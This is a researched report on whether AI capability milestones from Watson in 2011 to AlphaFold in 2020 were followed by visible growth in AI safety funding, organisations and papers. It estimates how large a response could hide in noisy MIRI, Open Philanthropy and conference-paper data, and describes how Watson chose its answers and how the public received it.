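# AI capability milestones that were not followed by visible growth in AI safety work

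## What the question is, and the milestones it concerns

AI safety is the field that tries to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence, especially the risk that people misuse very capable systems or lose control of them, causing severe harm. In 1965, before the field existed, the mathematician I. J. Good called an "ultraintelligent machine" the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to stay under control. Paid work on the problem began around 2000 and stayed very small for more than a decade. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, governments took up the issue after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022.

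In the years between, researchers reached several landmarks that made headlines or changed their own discipline. A computer won a television quiz, a neural network transformed image recognition, programs beat professionals at difficult video games, and another program worked out the shapes of proteins. Safety work did not visibly grow after any of them, judging by budgets, staff lists and publication counts. The questions are why it didn't, and how much the lack of recorded growth proves when the safety field was so small that a real response might have left no mark.

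### What counts as AI safety work

In this report, AI safety work means paid work whose stated aim is to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Counting only paid work excludes much of the field as it was in 2011, when people debated the subject in their spare time on blogs such as LessWrong. Requiring a stated safety aim excludes engineers who make systems more reliable for ordinary commercial reasons. The focus on severe harm excludes most of AI ethics, a larger neighbouring movement that Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe as concerned with bias, transparency and the distribution of power. They warn that the split is rough, since both camps worry about manipulation, privacy and deception.

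Other counts of AI safety work define the field differently. The timeline includes any effort to reduce risks from AI, however severe the risk. Campos and Schiff include only efforts that address extreme risks and run through private philanthropy. A tax-funded government institute therefore fits the first definition but, on a strict reading, not the second. Funders also have their own criteria for what they will fund. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, from Coefficient Giving, includes extreme misuse of AI, such as the design of bioweapons. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until recently, was the field's main donor for years. Because of these differences in scope, two counts of the same year can differ a good deal without either containing a mistake.

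In 2011 and 2012 there was so little AI safety work that it hardly mattered where one drew its boundary. Two organisations did most of it. One was the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, initially to build a friendly, self-improving AI. According to Campos and Schiff, its staff turned to the dangers in 2005, after concluding that such a machine might wipe people out. The other was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had led since 2005 and which studied threats to human survival in general, including AI. Open Philanthropy's (2013) notes of a conversation with the researcher Carl Shulman about who explicitly worked on such threats also list the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Seth Baum and colleagues had recently founded.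 The money came from a few private donors, chiefly the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn.

Even these organisations were only partly doing research. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Singularity Institute said it had "largely focused on movement-building" for twelve years and was now making a major transition. A month earlier its director, Luke Muehlhauser, had published *How can I reduce existential risk from AI* (2012). He named his own institute and Bostrom's as the obvious places to donate for strategic research, said the two had produced most of the articles he cited, and called the work early-stage. Growth after that was slow. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put each institute's annual budget at about $1 million. Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* counted seven research fellows at MIRI, then the largest research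 group, at the end of 2016.

Visible growth means a rise in funding, staff, organisations or papers that stands out from ordinary year-to-year variation. This condition is hard to meet in a field this small. If one donor's decision to give in January instead of December can change an institute's annual income by a fifth, a rise of a tenth in that income is too small to count as visible growth.

### The milestones

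A capability milestone is a dated public result in which an AI system does something no earlier system had done, or does something far better than earlier systems did. The eight results below come from five systems. The date in each row is the month when the public could first learn of the result.

| Date | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | Watson (IBM) | Beat the two best-known champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* on television |
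| Autumn 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | Won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin |
| August 2018 | OpenAI Five (OpenAI) | Lost two close games of *Dota 2* to professional players at the game's main tournament |
| December 2018 | AlphaFold (DeepMind) | Came first in a blind contest in predicting the shapes of proteins |
| January 2019 | AlphaStar (DeepMind) | Beat two professional players of *StarCraft II*, 5–0 each |
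| April 2019 | OpenAI Five (OpenAI) | Beat the reigning world champions at *Dota 2*, 2–0 |
| October 2019 | AlphaStar (DeepMind) | Reached the top league of *StarCraft II* under limits like those on human players |
| November 2020 | AlphaFold, new version (DeepMind) | Matched laboratory accuracy on about two thirds of the contest's proteins |

Millions watched IBM's question-answering computer, Watson, play *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, according to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600 (Oberman, 2011, *Computer creams human 'Jeopardy!' champs*). AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, also won by a wide margin, in a less public contest to identify what photographs showed. Each program had five guesses per photograph, and all five of AlexNet's were wrong on 15.3%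 of the test pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

The first OpenAI Five entry, from August 2018, records two defeats, and readers who apply the definition strictly could leave it out with little loss. *Dota 2* is a five-a-side fantasy battle game in which each side sees only part of the map. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) lists the two losses under "Milestone" because the program had kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game, against much better players than it had met before, and because the team had just lifted the last major restriction on the rules. OpenAI Five beat the world champions on 13 April 2019, which OpenAI's *Dota 2 with large scale deep reinforcement learning* (2019) describes as the first time an AI system defeated world champions at an esports game.

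AlphaStar's two rows differ in a similar way. DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), described a program that could play only one of the game's three races and could take in everything visible on the map at once, whereas a human has to move a camera. A prototype that had to use the camera lost an exhibition game. By October, when DeepMind published *AlphaStar: Grandmaster level in StarCraft II* (2019), the program played all three races through a camera with a cap on its speed, and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

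The AlphaFold results come from CASP, a contest that structural biologists hold every two years. Teams predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, while laboratories determine the true shapes separately. Feldman (2018), in *DeepMind Stops Playing Games, Debuts AI Software for Predicting Protein Structures*, covered AlphaFold's first win on 3 December 2018. Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020) reported in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* that AlphaFold produced high-accuracy structures for 24 of the 43 hardest targets, those with no similar known protein to use as a guide. The next best method managed 14. Two years later, the new version scored above 90 out of 100 on about two thirds of the targets. One of the organisers, in CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research*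 (2020), called the problem "largely solved for single proteins".

### From a result to a record

A milestone can lead to safety work, and to a trace of that work, only through a chain of events with five links:

1. A laboratory announces a result.
2. The public, or at least some specialists, notice it.
3. Someone judges that it bears on the risks of general AI, meaning a system that could match or outdo people at any mental task.
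4. That person has money, staff or an organisation to act with.
5. The action enters a record that somebody later counts.

A hypothetical example shows why the links are hard to tell apart afterwards. Suppose two safety institutes together spend $2.0 million a year, and a firm builds a program that drafts contracts better than any lawyer. Anna, a rich donor, reads about it, decides that machines are closer to general ability than she had thought, and gives the institutes $500,000. Their yearly totals are $2.0 million, $2.0 million and $2.5 million, so a historian can see an increase after the milestone.

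Any link in this chain can fail. The firm may keep its program secret. It may announce the program at a trade fair, but Anna never hears about it. She may hear about it and admire it, but decide that drafting contracts has nothing to do with general AI. She may decide that it does, but keep her money because both institutes tell her they can find nobody to hire. Or she may give the half million to a university, where the accountants record it under philosophy. In all five cases the recorded total for the third year is $2.0 million, so a historian can't tell from the flat line which one happened, even though in the last case Anna's money paid for exactly the work in question.

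Only other kinds of evidence can separate the links: press coverage and audiences for the second, what people in the field wrote at the time for the third, and lists of existing institutions and funders for the fourth. The first link holds for all eight results in the table, since a result has to be public to count as a milestone. However, a few insiders knew about some results earlier. OpenAI (2019) noted that both its own program and AlphaStar had beaten good professionals in private before either won in public.

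The chance that one person gets from the announcement to the record is the product of the chances at each link, given that the earlier links held. If a reader has even odds at each of the four links after the announcement, the result is one in sixteen, and even odds are generous. For any single reader, the normal outcome is to leave no record. A milestone has many readers, but some breaks affect all of them at once. If no organisation exists that could take on staff, for example, the fourth link fails for every reader. But a single very rich reader can change the whole data series. Elon Musk's gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 was about ten times the annual budget that GiveWell reported that year for either MIRI or the Oxford institute.

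### Three claims that sound alike

"Nothing happened after Watson" can mean at least three things. Taken literally, it means that nobody gave money, took a job or wrote a paper because of the milestone. A table of budgets could not establish this, because it is a claim about the decisions of many people.

A weaker reading is that the records show no change. Some responses may have been too small, too slow or of the wrong kind to appear in them, and Muehlhauser's 2012 guide suggests that such responses may have been common. He advised people who were unsure what to do to begin with "meta-work", which meant earning money, gaining skills and building a community. They could store their resources in a donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor makes grants later) or in themselves. One of his examples, Vladimir Nesov, had spent most of the previous few years improving his mathematics before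 he turned to research full-time. Someone who was alarmed by AlexNet and took this advice would have left no trace in 2013, and nobody would have connected a grant or paper that came years later with an image-recognition contest.

The yearly highlights in the *Timeline of AI safety* mention the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 as well as ChatGPT, but not OpenAI Five, AlphaStar or AlphaFold. These omissions are weak evidence that the three influenced no one, because the highlights for 2016 also leave out AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players that year. The compilers may have had little interest in games and proteins.

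The remaining possibility is that something changed outside what the counts include. A student who saw AlphaFold and went into computational biology responded to the milestone, as did an investor who bought shares in DeepMind's parent company. Some responses were even motivated by safety. In the discussion under Muehlhauser's guide, one commenter knew of at least three people who appeared to be investing in companies that were trying to build general AI, in order to steer them towards caution. In its January 2019 announcement, DeepMind suggested that AlphaStar's training methods might help the study of safe and robust AI. If engineers developed the methods further for that reason, a list of safety organisations would not include them. The flat counts are therefore consistent both with uncounted responses and with the literal claim that nothing changed. The phrase "no visible growth" means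 only that the records show no growth.

### Three rival explanations

Some milestones did precede a burst of safety work, and there are three main candidates for what made the difference.

Salience is the attention a result gets from the press and the public. On this account, these milestones were not followed by visible growth in AI safety work because they reached too few people or held their interest too briefly.

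Domain means the kind of task a milestone involved and how general the ability seemed. Quiz questions, photographs, video games and proteins may each have seemed too specialized to have any bearing on general AI, which would put the break at the third link.

Timing refers to whether arguments, organisations, funders and people free to respond were already in place when the result came. If timing explains the lack of visible growth, the same result a few years later would have drawn money and staff to safety work, and the fourth link was the weak one.

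## How large a response would have to be to show in the records

Each of these explanations assumes that little or nothing followed the milestones. The evidence for this is a few short yearly series on money, organisations and papers. Some of them vary so much even in uneventful years that a sizeable response could go unnoticed. We can estimate roughly how large that response could be.

### The series side by side

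The longest series comes from Form 990, the tax return that most American charities must file each year. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives MIRI's figures from 2010 to 2024, including contributions, which are the gifts and grants it received each year. MIRI is a fair stand-in for the field in the early years, when it was one of the two institutes that did most of the safety work.

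The column of new organisations comes from a 2025 list of 70 technical and 45 non-technical (policy, governance and advocacy) safety groups. Groups that appear twice count once. The paper count starts in 2019 and covers papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) that a language model classed as AI safety from their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Milestones | Contributions to MIRI | Ratio to previous year | MIRI's spending | New organisations | Safety papers |
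|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | | $756,002 | | $0.64m | 1 | |
| 2011 | Watson (Feb) | $664,211 | 0.88 | $0.96m | 1 | |
| 2012 | AlexNet (autumn) | $1,006,055 | 1.51 | $1.31m | 1 | |
| 2013 | | $1,329,419 | 1.32 | $0.70m | 1 | |
| 2014 | | $1,237,556 | 0.93 | $0.95m | 4 | |
| 2015 | | $1,584,114 | 1.28 | $1.65m | 0 | |
| 2016 | | $2,277,661 | 1.44 | $1.76m | 6 | |
| 2017 | | $5,846,451 | 2.57 | $2.12m | 3 | |
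| 2018 | OpenAI Five loses (Aug), AlphaFold (Dec) | $5,518,515 | 0.94 | $3.66m | 6 | |
| 2019 | AlphaStar (Jan, Oct), OpenAI Five (Apr) | $4,548,281 | 0.82 | $6.05m | 3 | 9 |
| 2020 | AlphaFold, new version (Nov) | $7,629,217 | 1.68 | $7.72m | 5 | 26 |
| 2021 | | $25,771,321 | 3.38 | $6.81m | 11 | 31 |
| 2022 | | $1,598,557 | 0.06 | $5.33m | 16 | 48 |

Open Philanthropy's grants, the largest source of funding in the later years, need separate treatment because a single award can make up most of a year's total.

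Contributions to MIRI vary too much from year to year for a fall in one year to show that a milestone had no effect. They fell by 12% in the year of Watson and by 18% in the year of the big video-game victories, but they also fell in 2014 and 2018, and in other years they rose by half for no obvious reason.

### The bar for MIRI's income

The detection threshold is the smallest rise that stands out from this kind of wobble. For MIRI's contributions, the calculation takes four steps.

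1. Divide each year's contributions by the previous year's. For 2011 that is 664,211 ÷ 756,002 = 0.88.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each ratio. Logarithms treat rises and falls alike: a doubling becomes +0.69 and a halving −0.69. The ten values for 2011 to 2020 are −0.13, 0.42, 0.28, −0.07, 0.25, 0.36, 0.94, −0.06, −0.19 and 0.52.
3. Find their average, 0.23, and their standard deviation, 0.35, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average. An average of 0.23 corresponds to growth of 26% a year.
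4. Add two standard deviations to the average, which gives 0.94, and turn the result back into a ratio: e^0.94 ≈ 2.56.

So one year's giving has to reach roughly two and a half times the previous year's before it stands out. The threshold of two standard deviations is a convention. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, an ordinary year exceeds it by chance about once in 44 years, and the chance of at least one such year in a ten-year period is about one in five.

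MIRI raised $756,002 in 2010, the year before Watson's quiz show appearance. Typical growth would have brought that to about $950,000 in 2011, but a response to Watson would have been certain to show in these records only if the total had reached $1.93 million. Donors moved by the show would have had to add nearly $1 million, more than MIRI had raised in all of 2010.

Only 2017 and 2021 clear the bar, and 2017 barely does, at 2.57 against 2.56. That year is also one of the ten used to set the bar. Without it, the other nine years have an average of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.27, and the bar drops to 1.98, though no other year up to 2020 reaches even that. Ten years is also a small sample for estimating both an average and a spread. The standard allowance for this, which uses Student's t-distribution in place of the bell curve, raises the bar from 2.56 to about 2.9. The bar is therefore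 somewhere between two and three.

Cryptocurrency prices soared in both of those years, and gifts from people who had grown rich on them are a likely cause of the jumps. The full tax forms carry more detail, but ProPublica's summaries give only a single total for each year's contributions, so they don't show how much came as cryptocurrency. The 2017 jump also has a second cause. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, up from $500,000 in 2016. How much of the jump this explains depends on how MIRI recorded the grant. If MIRI entered the whole grant as income for 2017, its gifts from other sources rose from $1.78 million to $2.10 million, an unremarkable 18%. If it entered only a third, they rose from $1.78 million to $4.60 million, and 2017 still just exceeds the threshold.

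The 2021 jump in giving was a windfall that did not last. MIRI's contributions in 2022 were a sixteenth of their 2021 level. Its net assets rose from $9.6 million to $29.6 million over 2021 while its spending fell, so whatever the donors' motives, most of the money did not fund additional safety work at the time.

The calculation assumes that growth in one year is independent of growth in the next, which is doubtful. A windfall in one year makes a fall in the next likely, as in 2022, while a grant spread over three years tends to make growth in those years more alike. Among the ten ratios, the correlation between neighbouring years is about −0.16, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few pairs. No records cover a longer period, so the assumption can't be tested on more data.

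Allowing for delay raises the threshold further. A donor who watched a match in April may give the following winter, and MIRI may spend the gift years later. MIRI's contributions first jumped in 2017, but its spending rose from $2.1 million that year to $7.7 million in 2020. Someone who saw only the spending figures could mistake this rise for a response to the game victories, although MIRI had received part of the money before any of them. Allowing two years for a response instead of one doubles the average growth to 0.46 and multiplies the standard deviation by √2, to 0.50. The threshold is then e^1.46, a little over four times the starting level.

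MIRI also becomes less representative of the field as the field grows. Elon Musk's $10 million gift in 2015 went to the Future of Life Institute, and MIRI's income rose by an ordinary 28% that year. Farquhar's spending estimates cover the whole field, but only from 2014 to 2017, and none of the eight results dates from those years.

### When one grant makes the year

Open Philanthropy's giving varies even more from year to year. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis written as a trial task for the research group Epoch, fitted a straight line to the inflation-adjusted yearly totals of 107 grants from the funder's database, covering 2015 to 2021. The line rises by $9.3 million a year. The analysis reports 90% confidence in that increase, calculated by subtracting the p-value of 0.11 from one. This misreads the p-value, which is the chance of finding a slope at least this steep, up or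 down, if there were no trend. At the usual 5% threshold, seven years of the main donor's grants do not establish that its giving grew.

The same figures give a detection threshold. The standard error of the slope, $4.88 million, equals the scatter of the yearly totals around the line divided by √28, where 28 is the sum of the squared distances of the seven years from their midpoint. The scatter is therefore about $26 million. Working back from the analysis's forecast for 2025 gives an average year of about $31 million, in 2020 dollars. A year near the middle of the period would have to reach about $83 million, or 2.7 times the average, to stand two standard deviations above the line. A $20 million response to AlphaStar, more than four times MIRI's income for 2019, would have been too small to distinguish from the scatter.

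The scatter comes from a few very large awards. In a comment under the analysis, its author reported that grant sizes fit a lognormal distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. The clearest case is the March 2017 grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy (2017) described it as $10 million a year for three years, but the database records all $30 million in one month, about as much as the funder gave to all AI work in an average year. If the grant were spread over its three years, the totals for 2018 and 2019, the years of the game results, would each rise by $10 million, but the increase would not be a response to those results.

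It is also debatable whether the grant should count as safety work. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI research. Without the grant, safety funding in 2017 looks much lower.

Open Philanthropy's AI grants dated 2022 total about $72 million, and a fifth of that is a single entry of $14.5 million, recorded in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022). The entry covers a group of projects and names no single recipient, so a tally by recipient can easily miss it. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists more than 320 grants across all years, worth more than $450 million in total. The average grant is about $1.4 million, and the OpenAI grant was about twenty times that.

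Grants also reach the database late. A commenter on the yearly totals in *Historical EA funding data* (Jacco, 2025) pointed out that the database might be missing as much as half of that year's spending on global catastrophic risks. The gaps for 2011 or 2019 have had time to close, but anyone who looked for a response a few months after a milestone would have undercounted the money, whatever donors had done.

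### Papers after the game victories

The usual measure of ordinary variation in a count of papers is the square root of the count, which assumes that papers appear independently of each other. For the nine papers in 2019 it is three, so two standard deviations above nine is 15, and the 26 papers of 2020 are well beyond that. But both counts vary by chance, so a fair comparison divides the difference between them by the square root of their sum. By that measure, the next year needs at least 20 papers to reach two standard deviations if the first year had nine, 43 if it had 26, and 49 if it had 31.

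The 2020 count exceeds its threshold. This is some evidence against the view that nothing followed the game results, because the count came straight after the game victories of 2019. The submission dates also fit a response to those victories. Researchers submit papers to these conferences about half a year ahead, so most of the 2020 papers went in between autumn 2019 and the middle of 2020.

The rise from 9 safety papers to 26 is only weak evidence of a response, partly because the conferences also grew, from 2,701 accepted papers to 3,669. Safety's share rose from 0.33% to 0.71%. Had the share stayed the same, the 35 safety papers would have split about 15 to 20 between the two years. The actual split is two standard deviations from that, about the limit of what chance would usually produce. But this calculation treats each paper as independent, and papers often come in clusters from the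 same laboratory or group of students. The real variation is therefore larger, which puts the rise within the ordinary range.

Classification errors also matter when the counts are this small. If the language model misclassified three in every thousand ordinary papers as safety papers, it would add about eight false entries in 2019, nearly that year's entire count, and about eleven in 2020.

The topics of the safety papers also suggest that their growth had another cause. From 2020 to 2022 the largest group dealt with adversarial robustness, the ability of a system to withstand inputs designed to fool it. Researchers had worked on that for years, mostly with image classifiers, and a victory at *StarCraft II* gives little reason to take it up. OpenAI's language model GPT-2, released in February 2019, is at least as plausible a cause. Because the series begins in 2019, nobody can check whether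 the number of safety papers was already growing before the games.

The growth after 2022 is large enough to see directly in the counts. The number of papers rose from 48 in 2022 to 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025, and had reached 999 in 2026 before that year's NeurIPS. The increase from 2023 to 2024 is about nine standard deviations from what an unchanged share would produce.

### Lists drawn up afterwards

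New organisations are the hardest series to interpret because the numbers are so low. By the same rule as for papers, if one organisation starts in a year, seven must start the next year for the increase to stand out. From 2011 to 2022, only 2016 stands out, with six new organisations after none in 2015. That result depends on when OpenAI started, which the list gives as 2016 but Good Ventures gives as 2015. With the 2015 date, the counts become one and then five, which is too small an increase to stand out.

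The compiler searched the web, used a chatbot's research tool to find more groups, and then visited each group's site to estimate its staff. This method favours organisations that still existed in 2025. Only three of the 70 technical entries have a closing year, and a group that opened in 2012 and folded in 2014 would have left little to find. The list also omits some groups that lasted, such as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which was already at work in 2013. Such omissions affect the early years most, so the list may understate how much safety work followed Watson and AlexNet.

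The problem is worse for staff numbers. The list totals about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers make one) in 2025, against about 400 in the compiler's estimate for 2022. But it gives only one staff figure for each organisation, with no history. Projecting those figures back in time gives 51 technical safety staff in 2011, 30 of them at DeepMind, which was then a start-up about a year old. A curve built this way can't show hiring at existing organisations, which would probably have been the most common response to a milestone.

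Readers who worked at listed organisations raised similar problems. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, argued that the list measures the number of people at organisations that call themselves safety organisations. Many researchers do safety work under another name, and some employees of safety groups do something else. He expected the undercount to be the larger error, and thought his own centre had about 18 technical staff where the list had 10. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, thought the list overcounted his centre. It gave a figure of 25 people, though perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of very advanced AI.

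The compiler agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the field, and said he might add a category for everyone else. He also conceded that he had guessed what fraction of each non-technical group counted and may have guessed too high. The broad picture of a field that grew several times over after 2020 still holds, but the list cannot be used to detect a rise of a third in 2013 or 2019.

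### What a flat line rules out

A response above the threshold would have been bound to show in the records. A flat line also limits how large any response that did occur could have been, and we can estimate that limit by working backwards from the recorded figure. If MIRI's growth in 2011 would have been two standard deviations below average without Watson, its contributions would have dropped to 62% of the 2010 figure, or about $469,000. They were actually $664,211, so Watson could have raised them by a factor of up to 1.4, or about $195,000, and the year would still look like a decline.

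The table applies this to each milestone, using the larger spread for the two-year figures. The starting point is the last calendar year that had ended, or nearly ended, when the result came out.

| Milestone | Change in MIRI's contributions after one year | Largest response this could hide | Change after two years | Largest response this could hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson, February 2011 | × 0.88 | × 1.4 | × 1.33 | × 2.3 |
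| AlexNet, autumn 2012 | × 1.32 | × 2.1 | × 1.23 | × 2.1 |
| AlphaFold, December 2018, and the game results of January and April 2019 | × 0.82 | × 1.3 | × 1.38 | × 2.4 |
| AlphaStar, October 2019 | × 1.68 | × 2.7 | × 5.67 | × 9.7 |
| AlphaFold, November 2020 | × 3.38 | × 5.4 | × 0.21 | no usable limit |

For Watson, MIRI's filings rule out a doubling of its income within the year, but over two years they rule out only a tripling. For AlexNet, the largest increase they allow is slightly more than a doubling over either period. These limits apply only to MIRI. A donor alarmed by Watson or AlexNet could have given to Oxford instead, and none of the series here would show it.

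After the early game victories, "no visible growth" is true of MIRI's income, undecided for Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, and doubtful for conference papers. The ceiling of 1.3 in 2019 makes these victories look like the firmest case, but by then MIRI took in about a seventh of what Open Philanthropy gave in an average year, and Open Philanthropy's totals can't show a change much smaller than $50 million. The number of papers did increase. Allowing for chance in both counts, their share of the conferences in 2020 was anywhere from unchanged to 4.6 times the 2019 share. The funding records rule out very little for AlphaStar's October result, because the 2021 windfall falls within its two years.

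The windfall also makes MIRI's income useless for measuring the response to the second AlphaFold result. Contributions more than tripled in the first year and collapsed in the next, so the upper limit on any response depends entirely on which year the comparison ends. Conference papers give a more useful limit. Safety's share of them fell from 0.71% in 2020 to 0.66% in 2021, which rules out a rise of more than about 1.6 times. Extending the comparison to 2022 raises that limit to 2.2 times. Eleven new organisations opened in 2021, up from five the year before but short of the 14 needed for growth to be visible. Even 14 could not have been attributed to AlphaFold alone, because OpenAI had released GPT-3 in the middle of 2020.

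## Public attention without a response: Watson on Jeopardy! in 2011

IBM staged Watson's 2011 match for a mass television audience. Gifts to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, fell by 12% that year, which suggests that public attention alone is not enough to bring money and people into AI safety.

### How Watson chose its answers

*Jeopardy!* contestants hear a clue and race to press a buzzer. Whoever presses first may answer, and gains the clue's dollar value if right or loses it if wrong. A good player therefore has to judge how likely an answer is to be right before committing to it, and IBM's engineers built Watson around that judgement. In their own overview, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, describe a process with roughly five steps:

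1. Programs parse the clue and look for the word that gives the type of answer. In a clue about a chess "maneuver", that word narrows the search to things like castling.
2. Watson searches a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, with no internet connection, and collects several hundred candidate answers. For about 85% of clues the right answer was among the top 250.
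3. The system puts each candidate back into the clue, which turns the clue into a statement, and many programs working in parallel score the evidence for and against it.
4. A model trained on earlier questions weighs all these scores and merges them into one confidence figure per candidate.
5. Watson presses the buzzer if its best candidate's confidence exceeds a threshold.

Watson's confidence figures were calibrated, meaning they matched how often it was right. Chris Welty, one of the engineers, told a university panel that Watson was wrong 20% of the time when its confidence was 80%.

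The confidence Watson needed before answering changed during the game. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) gives the rule for the simplest case, when both opponents have already answered wrongly. W₀ is Watson's chance of winning the match if it stays silent, W₊ if it answers correctly and W₋ if it answers wrongly. At confidence c, its chance of winning if it answers is c × W₊ + (1 − c) × W₋, which is higher than W₀ when c is greater than (W₀ − W₋) ÷ (W₊ − W₋). For example, if Watson is well ahead and the three chances are 90%, 92% and 80%, it should answer only when its confidence is above 10 ÷ 12, or 83%. If it is behind and the chances are 20%, 30% and 16%, the threshold drops to 4 ÷ 14, or 29%.

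An earlier IBM system, adapted to the quiz in four weeks, got 13% of clues right. Human winners typically got to answer 40–50% of the clues and were right on 85–95% of those. In autumn 2010, Watson won 39 of 55 practice games against people who had reached the late rounds of the show's annual tournament. IBM taped the match against Jennings and Rutter on 14 January 2011, and it aired over three evenings in mid-February. Watson won with more than three times either opponent's score.

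Watson's most famous moment was its wrong answer to the last clue of the first game. The clue, in the category "U.S. Cities", described a city with one airport named after a war hero and another after a battle. Both humans correctly answered Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011), a report of a talk by the project's leader, David Ferrucci, gives Watson's confidence as 14% for Toronto, 11% for Chicago and 10% for Omaha. Watson would not have answered an ordinary clue with such low confidence, but every contestant must answer the final one. If its confidence was well calibrated, an answer at 14% would be wrong about six times in seven. Watson had bet only $947 of its $36,681.

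Watson could name a Canadian city because its engineers had stopped treating categories as strict filters. When they had earlier required it to answer "month" questions with one of the twelve calendar months, it missed a clue whose answer was Ramadan.

### An audience of millions

The match drew millions of viewers and, as Ferrucci (2013) recalled, headlines around the world. The travel blog The Expeditioner called it a ratings bonanza in *Watson Flubs Travel-Related Final Question On Jeopardy* (2011). Carnegie Mellon University's *Watson Wins Jeopardy Challenge* (2011) described a standing-room-only crowd for the last episode, and in June nearly 2,000 computer scientists heard Ferrucci explain the system.

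The match's effect on public attention to AI in general is harder to judge. The best long series comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016). They collected more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and kept every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", about 8,000 paragraphs. Three paid workers rated each paragraph for relevance, for optimism or pessimism, and for specific hopes and fears. Fast and Horvitz then calculated the share of the newspaper's articles that discussed AI each year.

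That share began to climb steeply in late 2009, more than a year before the match, so Watson may have contributed to the rise but can't have started it. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear, and point to the revival of neural networks and to a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers on the field's long-term future. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the period. Fear of losing control of AI took up a growing share of the coverage, but the workers found only 231 mentions of it in thirty years. Even that count is generous, since one worker's vote was enough to include a mention.

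Watson is hard to find in the results. Among the keywords most typical of AI articles, chess stands out in the late 1990s, after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, while the sample for 2010–2015 includes driverless vehicles, computer vision and "doomsday" but nothing about quiz shows. The study is poorly suited to measuring attention to Watson, though. It counts by year, which blurs a three-day event, and it would have missed any article that called Watson a supercomputer and used none of the three search terms.

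### "Heuristic database lookups"

LessWrong readers were probably the people most ready to connect the match with AI risk. On the thread *IBM's "Watson" program to compete against "Jeopardy" champions tonight*, one commenter expected a "media frenzy", with some spillover to the Singularity Institute, and hoped it would be well used. Another thought the press and LessWrong were overly impressed by "heuristic database lookups". This commenter argued that a quiz played to a computer's strengths and that big databases of linked keywords had turned out to be a dead end in the 1980s. Someone replied that the old databases had failed because they had to be enormous and people had to enter the facts by hand, and that Watson had largely overcome both problems.

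The computer scientist Scott Aaronson predicted that people who expected a technological singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, would react to Watson with "meh, trivial" more than with "told you so". Aaronson (2011) found Watson impressive, though he thought the buzzer gave it an unfair edge. He also reasoned that if nobody could have built Watson in 2000, machines that handle language might have needed more computing power, not a deep theory of the brain. Of his points, this one might have worried a safety donor most. One of his readers noted that Watson's hardware ran at about 80 teraflops, while the fastest supercomputer of late 2000 managed 4.9. Asked whether he now expected human-like AI sooner, Aaronson joked that he had cut his estimate from 5,000 years to 4,000, and had made up both numbers.

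Ben Goertzel wanted to build general AI and had been the Singularity Institute's director of research. In *Watson*, Goertzel (2011) admitted to feeling excitement and some pride in his field, but considered the machine much closer to a "supercharged search engine" than to a "prototype robot overlord". He still expected its technologies to play a part in eventual human-level AI. A blogger for The New Atlantis (2011) was harsher, describing Watson as search technology with a little language processing added.

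Such dismissals show little sign of the AI effect, in which people change their minds and stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The person who opened the LessWrong thread already thought before the first broadcast that trivia was probably one of the easier challenges. *Our Robots, Ourselves* (Brabham, 2011), by a media scholar with no particular interest in AI risk, comes closest to the effect. Brabham was in awe of Watson's grasp of language but sorry that it had taken the magic out of the game and its champions.

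Ferrucci and colleagues reported that Watson could simply look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2% of clues, so the sceptics' complaint about database lookups was wrong as a description of the program. Text search alone wasn't enough either, because it found many answers but gave poor guidance on which ones to trust. A researcher in language parsing had guessed on LessWrong that Watson mostly picked out keywords. He withdrew the guess after reading the IBM paper and finding that the system did parse sentences, though he couldn't tell how much the parsing contributed.

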